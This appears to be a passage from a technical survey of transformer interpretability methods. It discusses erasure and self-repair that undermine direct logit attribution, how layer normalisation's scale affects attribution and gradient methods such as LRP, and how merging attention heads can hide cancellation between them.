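In gelu-4l, a four-layer language model, direct logit attribution gives substantial credit to a head whose output later heads almost completely remove. Researchers projected the residual stream after each block onto the output of head 0.2 (head 2 of the first layer), scaling the result so that 1 means the whole vector is present and 0 means none is. Across 300 texts, the median was about 1 from when the head wrote its output until the end of layer 1, and about 0 after the attention block in layer 2. Six heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, with projections that added up to a median of −0.90.

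To check that the removal was a response to head 0.2's output, the researchers subtracted that output from the value inputs of the layer 2 heads and left it in place for the rest of the model. Most of the removal stopped, so it depends on those heads reading head 0.2's output.

The researchers then chose four prompts on which attribution would mislead. After "I went to university at Michigan", for example, the model predicts "State", and head 0.2 gets sizeable credit. But when they gave the head unrelated text of the same length, its attribution hardly changed, while the same test strongly affected the heads with the highest attributions. Head 0.2 seems to respond mainly to position, so it is very unlikely to have helped select "State". These prompts were picked to expose the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs.

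A broader test used the logit difference between the model's top two tokens at each of about 30,000 positions. The attribution of head 0.2 correlated at only −0.159 with the combined attribution of the six heads, but those heads also do unrelated work. Counting only the part of their output that came from head 0.2 through their values gave a correlation of −0.716, where perfect cancellation would give −1. The attributions still add up to the correct total, because the credit to head 0.2 and the negative scores of the six heads offset each other, but the attribution of head 0.2 is misleading by itself.

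It's harder to say how common erasure is in large models. Csordás and colleagues interpret an update that points against the residual stream as erasing features, which would make erasure common in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B. But we can't tell from the angle between an update and the whole stream which component's output the update removes.

### Early contributions in a growing stream

An early contribution can also become less important without being erased. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, cite earlier work that found that the residual stream's length grows exponentially, much faster than the square-root growth expected from unrelated updates of equal length. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times longer. A vector added at layer 5 and left unaltered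 keeps its length, but each block reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size, so the vector is only about a fifth as large in the copy that layer 41 reads.

One proposed explanation for the residual stream's growth is that a model can overshadow old content more easily than it can delete it. Deleting a vector means writing its exact negative, but a block receives only the normalised copy, which doesn't contain the vector's original length. Writing slightly longer vectors at each layer avoids this problem. In GPT-2 XL, the attention heads' value and output matrices do grow with depth at about the same rate as the heads' outputs. In some models, however, the stream shrinks over part of its depth, and Csordás and colleagues note that most models train with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so discourages such growth.

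Direct logit attribution divides every vector by the final scale, so it measures early vectors when they are most diluted. A block soon after layer 5 would have read the same vector when it was much less diluted, and may have used it to compute something that later blocks depended on. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had almost no direct effect on the output but large total effects. A low attribution for an early component is therefore poor evidence that the component is unimportant.

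### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues compared direct and total effects in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts and measured the logit and the direct effects again.

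For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer also removes information that later layers use. After the removal of attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit by much more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which often lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. At layer 23, a linear fit of the compensation to the layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance.

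Wang and colleagues suggested that such behaviour might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect, known as self-repair, in single heads and on ordinary text. They ran models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families on up to a million tokens of training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when they replace the head, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when they replaced the head.

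The final layer normalisation can produce some of this compensation without any response from later heads or feed-forward layers. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, and a head contributes 1 of that. Removing the head leaves 9, but if the removal also shortens the residual stream vector, the normalisation divides by a smaller number. If this increases the remaining contributions by 2 per cent, the 9 becomes 9.18, and the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1. For one head in Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The number the normalisation divides by fell on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero.

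They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but caution that the figure is rough. The raw percentages were too extreme to average, so they kept only the tokens with the highest direct effects and limited each percentage to between 0 and 100.

Self-repair can also result from erasure. If one component adds $x$ to a logit and this causes a later one to add $-0.7x$, removing the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the last feed-forward layer that behave like this. When they replaced one head in Llama 7B, the strongest such neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons involved vary between prompts. In Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of the tokens tested.

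### Backup and negative heads

Both kinds of response occur in the circuit for "Mary" and "John". Its two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of "Mary" in a normal run. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how every later head's contribution changed when the three Name Movers were removed. The negative heads then lowered the logit of "Mary" by less, which accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

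Rushing and Nanda report that the eight backup heads, which take over when the Name Movers are missing, also copy names in ordinary text. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the Name Movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names in this task too. This suggests that something written to the stream after the Name Movers read it, perhaps by the Name Movers themselves, normally keeps the backup heads from copying names here.

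Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these responses separately in larger models on the same task. They removed the heads that contributed most to the right name, then calculated how much of the compensation came from weaker suppression, from changes in all other components, and from normalisation. After they removed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, compensation came to 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other components and 0.14 from normalisation.

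They also compared six Pythia models, removing a similar amount of direct contribution from each. In the table, a negative value means that the right name's lead over the wrong one grew after the removal. For the last two columns, they held heads at their original outputs so that those heads could not respond to the removal.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
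|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.354 | 0.464 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

The three smallest models compensated for the entire loss, while the largest lost about two thirds of what the heads had contributed. The smallest model had much more suppression to release, since its suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits (a quarter of the final lead), compared with 0.2 logits in the largest. In the four smaller models, the lead also peaks before the last layer and then falls, which would fit Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that suppression corrects an excess that the largest models don't produce.

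Backup heads still matter in the 12-billion-parameter model, where holding them at their original outputs increased the fall by about 0.30 logits. The net change in later heads' direct contributions was only 0.07, so adding up those changes can badly understate the effect of the heads' responses. These results come from one templated task, and the largest model is small by current standards, so they don't establish that self-repair disappears with scale.

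### Does the model respond to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition already exists in the intact model and that ablation only releases it, whereas the word "self-repair" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. They tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether factual statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons (the core) supplied just over half of the signal for the answer. They then varied the core's strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (its original value) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer).

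If later components switched on only after damage, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead, a component's contribution $E_r$ approximately followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A negative slope means that the component counteracts the core, so its contribution rises as the core weakens. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary" and "John" task followed such a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

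This is good evidence against a special reaction to damage in the cases they examined. It probably doesn't apply to all self-repair, because they selected directions associated with words for truth and falsity, and the lines flattened out when they pushed the core beyond its normal range.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30 per cent is far higher, but it isn't directly comparable because it is a share of a head's direct effect, not of the compensation. The interventions also differ, and replacing a neuron's value with its value on an opposite statement doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, as removing a head often does.

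### Why attribution and ablation can both be right

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) prefer attribution over patching, partly because it needs only one unmodified run. Without an intervention, components have nothing to compensate for, and there is no comparison prompt whose choice could affect the result. But attribution can overstate a component's importance by counting a vector that later heads cancel, whereas ablation can understate it because other components compensate for the loss.

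Two toy models, adapted from McGrath and colleagues, show why neither method is simply wrong. In both, a first component adds 2 to the logit of "Mary". In the backup model, a second component adds 2 only if that 2 is missing. In the erasure model, the second component always adds the negative of the first one's contribution. The table gives the final logit.

| Change to the model | Backup | Erasure |
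|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| Remove the first component | 2 | 0 |
| Remove the first, holding the second at its original output | 0 | −2 |
| Remove the second component | 2 | 2 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

In both models, direct logit attribution gives the first component 2, but removing it doesn't change the logit. In the backup model, the first component supplied the logit in the original run, which helps explain where the answer came from, but the answer would have survived without it, which is relevant to whether it is safe to delete. In the erasure model, the second component's −2 cancels the first component's 2, so reporting only the 2 would be misleading for either purpose. If the second component is held fixed, removing the first lowers the logit by 2 in both models, which matches the attribution.

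Removing a component and its backup together reveals the backup, but GPT-2 small has 156 heads and feed-forward layers, so testing every pair takes 12,090 runs per prompt. Pairs may not be enough either when a circuit has eight backup heads. Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair will seldom hide them, though researchers may wrongly include or exclude borderline ones. To reduce the problem, they suggest avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalisation scale, or using path patching to change only selected connections.

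## Layer normalisation: a scale that depends on every contribution

Direct logit attribution holds the last normalisation scale fixed so that the final residual stream can still be split into a sum of contributions. The scale is a single number per position that depends on every contribution, so changing one rescales all the others. With the scale fixed, the contributions add up exactly to what the model computed, but they may not match the effect of removing a component. If one instead lets the scale vary and uses gradients, the attributions to the inputs of a normalisation sum to almost zero.

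### The one step that isn't linear

For a vector $y$ with $d$ entries, LayerNorm, which BERT and GPT-2 use, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad s(y) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k (y_k - m(y))^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $m(y)$ is the mean of the entries, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama, leaves out the mean and the shift:

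$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y) = \frac{y}{\rho(y)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \rho(y) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k y_k^2 + \epsilon}$$

Subtracting the mean is linear because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so centring two vectors before or after adding them gives the same result. Multiplying each entry by a fixed number from $\gamma$ is also linear, and $\beta$ is a constant that does not depend on any input. The difficulty comes only from dividing by $s(y)$. If $y$ doubles, so does $s(y)$, and the output stays the same apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

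The divisor depends on how the contributions relate to one another as well as on their lengths. For RMSNorm with $y = \sum_j y_j$, and ignoring $\epsilon$,

$$d\,\rho(y)^2 = \sum_j \lVert y_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} y_j \cdot y_k$$

Removing a vector at right angles to the rest makes the divisor smaller, which enlarges everything that remains. Removing one that cancels a large part of the rest can make the divisor larger, which shrinks what remains.

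### Splitting the output exactly

Kobayashi and colleagues needed to carry their division of BERT's attention block through the normalisation that follows it. They showed that, for any sum $y = \sum_j y_j$,

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g_y(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

We derive this by writing both $y$ and its mean in the numerator as sums and giving each contribution its own fraction. Every fraction has the same denominator, $s(y)$, calculated from the whole vector in the observed run. The pieces and $\beta$ add up to exactly what the model computed.

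The common denominator also cancels when we compare the lengths of two pieces of the same output. The context-mixing ratio for BERT is such a comparison, so the size of the frozen scale does not affect it. Normalisation changed that ratio slightly, but only through the centring and $\gamma$.

Ferrando and Voita write the same step as a matrix. With the stream $x$ as a row vector and its standard deviation $\sigma$ held constant, $\mathrm{LN}(x) = xL + \beta$, where

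$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, C\, \mathrm{diag}(\gamma), \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ subtracts the mean, and $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ has the learned scales on its diagonal. In GPT-2, each normalised vector goes straight into a linear layer with some weights $W$ and bias $b$. One can therefore multiply the constant matrices together in advance:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)W + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, x W^{*} + b^{*}, \qquad W^{*} = C\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W, \quad b^{*} = \beta W + b$$

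This is called folding the normalisation into the next layer. Afterwards, the only part of the normalisation that varies with the input is the number $1/\sigma(x)$. GPT-2 small computes 25 such numbers per position, two in each layer and one before the logits.

Folding also makes it easier to see what an attention head moves from position $j$ to position $i$. Apart from constants, it is the vector $(\alpha_{ij}/\sigma_j)\,x_j W^{*}_{OV}$, where $W^{*}_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices with the folded constants. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and the scale at the source $\sigma_j$ are both frozen.

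### An exact split can still mispredict a removal

Suppose a stream with two entries is the sum of the contributions $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and that RMSNorm reads it with no learned scaling and a negligible $\epsilon$. (LayerNorm wouldn't work as an example here. Centring two unequal numbers always leaves a pair like $(a, -a)$, and the output is then $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ whatever the contributions were.)

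The sum is $(3, 4)$, and its root mean square is $\sqrt{(9 + 16)/2}$, or about 3.536. The normalised vector is therefore $(0.849, 1.131)$. The frozen split assigns the whole first coordinate, 0.849, to $(3, 0)$ because the first coordinate of $(0, 4)$ is zero.

Removing $(0, 4)$ leaves $(3, 0)$, whose root mean square is 2.121, so the first coordinate rises to 1.414 after normalisation. The second contribution had reduced the first coordinate's normalised value by making the divisor larger, although it added nothing to that coordinate.

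The table shows the credit that four methods assign for the first coordinate. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the output's sensitivity to that entry. The removal row shows how much the coordinate falls when only that contribution is deleted. Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a joint result, average the effect of adding a contribution over every possible order of adding them all.

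| Method | Credit to (3, 0) | Credit to (0, 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Gradient × input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Removal | 0.849 | −0.566 | 0.283 |
| Shapley values | 1.131 | −0.283 | 0.849 |

Shapley values add up to the output and also show that the second contribution reduced the first coordinate. The frozen-scale method requires only one run, but calculating Shapley values exactly requires the result for every subset of the contributions, and the final stream of GPT-2 small has more than 150 contributions.

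The error is extreme in this example because the removed contribution dominates the stream. If a vector at right angles to the rest is $p$ times as long as the whole stream vector, removing it multiplies all remaining contributions by $1/\sqrt{1 - p^2}$. This factor is 1.67 for $p = 0.8$, as in this example, 1.05 for $p = 0.3$, and 1.005 for $p = 0.1$.

For a single head in a wide model, the frozen scale is often nearly right. But even a small change in the scale can produce some self-repair, because it rescales everything else in the residual stream.

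### Why gradients lose the total

Gradient × input is popular because it needs just one backward pass. For a linear function with no constant term, the products of each input and its gradient add up to the output, so each product can be treated as that input's share of the output. In the example, the derivative of the first normalised coordinate is 0.181 with respect to the first entry and −0.136 with respect to the second. Multiplying these by the entries, 3 and 4, gives +0.543 and −0.543.

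They sum to zero because the sum measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow in proportion, and normalisation removes exactly that kind of change. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the general result for LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift. If $R(x_i)$ is the relevance, or credit, of an input entry and $R(y_j)$ that of an output entry, then

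$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

The bracket equals $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x))$. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total passes through.

Ali and colleagues treat this as a failure of conservation. They work with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the model's output score back one layer at a time. In LRP, each layer should pass on as much relevance as it receives, so that the input scores add up to the prediction. Gradient × input can be written as a particular set of LRP rules, and Ali and colleagues found that it does not conserve relevance in two places, normalisation and the attention head.

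Scores that total zero can't be read as shares of the output, though the separate scores can still be nonzero and useful, as the example shows. Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the model's output across many inputs. In a Transformer that classified images of handwritten digits, the two were almost anticorrelated.

### Treating the scale as a constant

Their remedy is to freeze the divisor during the backward pass. LayerNorm then becomes the linear map $Cx/\sigma$, and the usual LRP rule for linear layers applies:

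$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, C_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_{k}\, C_{kj}}\, R(y_j)$$

The constant $1/\sigma$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In practice, programmers don't have to implement this rule. They can mark the divisor as "detached", so that the software doesn't compute gradients through it, and then run ordinary gradient × input. In the two-entry example, the derivatives become 0.283 and 0, and the products 0.849 and 0. These are the same credits that the frozen split gives, because both methods treat the divisor as a constant.

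To test the scores, Ali and colleagues began with a sentence of only "unknown" tokens and restored the real ones, starting with the most relevant. They recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose (higher is better). In a second test they replaced real tokens with "unknown", starting with the least relevant, and measured the squared change in the logits (lower is better). The table gives the results for the film reviews in SST-2 and IMDB.

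| Method | Restoring, SST-2 | Restoring, IMDB | Replacing, SST-2 | Replacing, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 2.43 | 1.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Normalisation scale frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Freezing the normalisation scale accounts for nearly all of the gain in the first test on SST-2. Freezing only the attention weights helps much less, and on IMDB it slightly worsens the result of the first test. In both tests, the scale mattered more than the attention weights on all nine datasets that Ali and colleagues tried, which included tweets, dialogue, molecules and digits. Freezing both does bring an additional benefit in the second test.

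This is strong evidence that letting gradients flow through the divisor distorts the ranking of tokens. It is weaker evidence about the size of any one score, because both tests use the scores only to decide which tokens to restore or replace first. A sentence full of "unknown" tokens is also an unusual input. The text models all started from BERT, so the gain may be larger or smaller in a model that applies layer normalisation at a different point.

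Freezing both quantities brought the sum of the scores much closer to the output, though some discrepancies remained. Ali and colleagues attributed these to bias terms in the linear layers, which belong to no input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for Transformers had no rule for the activation function inside the feed-forward layers. Conservation must hold at every step for the final total to be right, so the missing rule may explain part of the remaining discrepancies.

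### The bias term and AttnLRP

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) criticise Ali and colleagues for excluding softmax and normalisation from the calculation without working out how best to attribute non-linear operations. Their approach starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear part plus a remainder. They divide the linear part among the inputs, while the remainder acts as a bias term and absorbs some of the relevance, which therefore reaches no input.

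For RMSNorm, expanding around the observed vector would be disastrous. The linear part is gradient × input, which sums to zero, so the bias term would absorb the entire output: 0.849 out of 0.849 in the example. Achtibat and colleagues accept that a decomposition without a bias term makes sense for an operation like RMSNorm, whose output is zero when its input is zero. (They argue for a bias term in softmax, which gives equal weights and not zeros when all its inputs are zero.)

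Freezing the scale produces such a decomposition. It is especially simple for RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract a mean, so each output entry depends only on the matching input entry and its relevance passes through unchanged. Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm spreads a little of each entry's relevance across all the entries.

Even exact conservation doesn't guarantee that scores match the effects of removing tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) masked one token at a time in BERT-base and compared the change in the logit with the token's score. Scores from an LRP method based on the work of Ali and colleagues had an average correlation with these changes of 0.52 on short film reviews and 0.26 on long ones. For AttnLRP, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.25. For integrated gradients, which also conserves a total by design, they were −0.05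 and 0.00.

In a purely linear network, conserved relevance would match the effect of removing each input, so any quantity that a method freezes or approximates could contribute to the gap between the two. You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's shortfall to its rules for softmax. They varied only how relevance passes through attention, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the normalisation scale.

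### Before or after the block

The frozen split works for GPT-2 and Llama, which normalise before each block, and for BERT, which normalises afterwards, but the number of scales along a route differs. Along the residual connections from the first attention layer's output to the end of the model, a vector passes through only one normalisation in GPT-2 small, the final one, and through 24 in BERT-base.

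The dilution can be the same in both designs. Suppose each of 24 blocks adds an unrelated vector a quarter as long as the stream it joins, and ignore the learned scales. Each addition lengthens the stream by about 3 per cent. If the model normalises the stream after every block, it shrinks the original vector by about 3 per cent each time, leaving 48 per cent of its length after 24 blocks. If the model normalises the stream only at the end, the original vector keeps its length while the stream grows to 2.07 times its starting length. The final normalisation then shrinks both by that factor, which again leaves the original vector at 48 per cent of its length.

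The learned scales affect the designs differently. In BERT, each $\gamma$ multiplies the entries of the stream itself, so an early contribution is rescaled unevenly 24 times and may change direction. Tracing it requires applying all 24 steps. In GPT-2, each $\gamma$ rescales only the copy passed to a block, and the original vector remains unchanged for the next block.

The placement of normalisation also changes which credit unmodified gradients lose. In BERT, the total collapses at each normalisation of the stream. In GPT-2, doubling the stream at the entrance to a feed-forward block leaves the block's output unchanged, because the block reads a normalised copy. Gradient × input therefore passes back credit for the vector carried over by the residual connection but loses the credit for what the block added. The total also collapses at GPT-2's final normalisation, where the whole stream passes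 through. Both designs need the frozen scale, but only GPT-2 allows it to be postponed until a component reads the stream.

### Removing normalisation from a trained model

A model can also be fine-tuned so that the scale is actually constant, rather than assumed to be. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) proposed this for GPT-2. According to *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), Baroni and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-2's LayerNorm layers in stages during fine-tuning with FakeLN, a linear substitute that divides by a fixed value instead of each token's own standard deviation. The resulting models make predictions without any LayerNorm, with a small increase in validation loss.

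Fine-tuning is necessary because the original weights rely on inputs of a standard size. If the divisor is fixed, a residual stream vector with twice the usual norm reaches the next block at twice the usual size.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* also tests removing normalisation gradually. During fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a shared gate starts with ordinary normalisation and decreases smoothly to zero. One variant removes every normalisation, and another keeps the last one to control the overall scale. In all four sizes of GPT-2, from Small to XL, the variant that kept the last normalisation had losses in the same range as the models from Baroni and colleagues.

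With a fixed number as the divisor, the split over contributions still holds after removing a contribution. In the two-entry example with the divisor fixed at 3.536, deleting $(0, 4)$ leaves the first coordinate at 0.849. If no normalisation remains before the logits, direct logit attribution gives the exact effect of deleting a component's output from the final stream while everything else stays the same. This does not hold for the variant that keeps the last normalisation. Its blocks read the stream through fixed linear maps, but its logits still depend on a scale that every contribution affects.

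Removing normalisation doesn't make a component's total effect easier to calculate, because the attention weights and feed-forward layers remain non-linear and later heads can still compensate for a missing one.

Fine-tuning also produces a different model, which could reach a similar loss using different heads. Anyone who uses the fine-tuned model to find a circuit in GPT-2 would need to repeat the main interventions on the original.

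## Multi-head attention: what is lost when heads are merged

An attention graph has one edge from position $j$ to position $i$ in each layer, but a layer of GPT-2 small has twelve heads that can move information along it. Each head $h$ adds its own vector, $\alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)$, at position $i$. To assign the edge a single number, a method has to merge twelve attention weights and twelve vectors. Some of those vectors may point in opposite directions, so the number can depend on whether the method merges the heads before or after measuring them.

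### Four ways to merge heads

Attention rollout averages the attention weights across heads. The average would be accurate only if every head transformed tokens in the same way and all the transformed vectors had the same length.

Two other methods use the vectors themselves. One adds the heads' vectors and measures the length of the sum, while the other measures each head's vector and adds the lengths:

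$$\Big\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\Big\rVert \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_h \big\lVert \alpha^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\big\rVert$$

The first number can never exceed the second, and they are equal only if all the vectors point the same way. A fourth method weights each head by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that head's attention weight.

Suppose a layer has two heads, and both give token A a weight of 0.8. One head transforms A into a vector $v$ and the other transforms it into $-0.9v$, so they add $0.8v$ and $-0.72v$. Both heads give token B a weight of 0.1 and transform it into $v$. For the gradient method, suppose also that adding $v$ raises the score of the predicted class by 1, and that smaller or negative multiples change it in proportion. The table gives lengths as multiples of the length of $v$.

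| Way of merging the heads | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Average the attention weights | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Add the vectors, then measure | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Measure each vector, then add | 1.52 | 0.2 |
| Multiply weights by gradients, then average | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| The same, but set negative products to zero first | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Three of the five rows rank A above B, although A changes the stream less. Later components read only the sum of the heads' outputs, which includes just $0.08v$ from A. Adding the vectors first therefore measures A's contribution correctly, but it doesn't show that the two heads nearly cancel each other. A token that both heads almost ignored could get the same score, yet removing the second head would increase A's contribution tenfold, from $0.08v$ to $0.8v$.

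In GPT-2 small, Name Mover head 10.0 and negative head 10.7 both attend to "Mary" from the final "to", but they push its logit in opposite directions. Merging the heads into a single edge would hide this difference.

Adding the lengths of the heads' separate outputs measures how much the heads write, but not how much remains once those outputs are summed. The total can be much larger than the length of the summed output even when no heads oppose each other. For twelve orthogonal vectors of length 1, the lengths add up to 12, but the vector sum has a length of only about 3.5.

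In the studies of BERT's whole attention block discussed earlier, Kobayashi and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues added the heads' vectors before measuring anything. For token A, both methods would therefore start from $0.08v$. In their first study of vector lengths, Kobayashi and colleagues measured each head separately when they compared types of token in BERT, but added the vectors first when they studied translation, so the two sets of results aren't measurements of quite the same thing.

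### Large weights on short vectors

The length of the transformed vectors varies even within a single head. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT-base the standard deviation of this length averaged 22 per cent of its mean across heads. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Most of the variation comes from the value and output matrices, since the length of the heads' inputs varies by only 12 per cent. In the heads they examined, these matrices stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

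Large weights tend to go with short vectors for several kinds of token besides the separator [SEP]. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.34 for [CLS], a marker at the start of BERT's input, and −0.25 for commas and full stops. The exact values need some caution because the vector's length is measured before multiplication by the attention weight according to the results table, but after it according to an appendix. For [SEP], per-head averages confirm the pattern in most heads.

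BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its vector, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. An average of attention weights would therefore miss most of this difference between common and rare words.

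In the translation experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether vector lengths give better answers than attention weights. They trained German-to-English models, used the attention from English to German positions to match each English word with a German one, and compared the results with human alignments. In the best layer of a model with four heads per layer, merged attention weights had an error rate of 29.8 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for the length of the summed vectors. Two established alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent.

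With eight heads per layer, the error rate rose to 38.7 per cent for attention weights and was 26.3 per cent for summed vectors. The gap is large, although the result for weights varied a lot between the five training runs. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have more heads that don't capture alignments. If those heads write short vectors, they would distort a merged attention weight much more than a summed vector. The comparison can't separate this effect from cancellation between heads, because the summed vectors reflect both.

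In the eight-head model, the single head with the longest average vectors had an error rate of 24.9 per cent, about as good as the best merged layer. In the four-head model, the head chosen this way had an error rate between 23.6 and 25.7 per cent in four training runs, but 77.5 per cent in the fifth. Vector length is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to which head matters.

### Weighting heads by gradients

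Neither attention weights nor vector lengths depend on which prediction one wants to explain. If a picture contains a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map for both. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed this by multiplying gradients for a chosen class by relevance scores for the attention weights, which they calculated with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. In a simpler version, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves:

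$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\left(0,\; \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \alpha^h_{ij}}\,\alpha^h_{ij}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the model's output for class $t$, and $H$ is the number of heads. The value vectors don't appear in the formula, but the gradient contains them. Changing $\alpha^h_{ij}$ slightly changes the attention output at position $i$ along $f^h(x_j)$, so the chain rule gives

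$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \alpha^h_{ij}} = f^h(x_j) \cdot g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $y_t$ with respect to the attention output at position $i$. A short vector therefore has a small gradient, as does a longer one in a direction that hardly affects the class. The product inside the brackets estimates how much the head's vector from token $j$ raises or lowers the class score, assuming that the rest of the model responds in a straight line.

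Chefer and colleagues keep only the positive products to highlight what supports the class. They criticise rollout for mixing positive and negative contributions, which can give a token a high score when its contributions should have cancelled. Dropping negative products also prevents two negative entries from multiplying to give a positive one when layers are combined.

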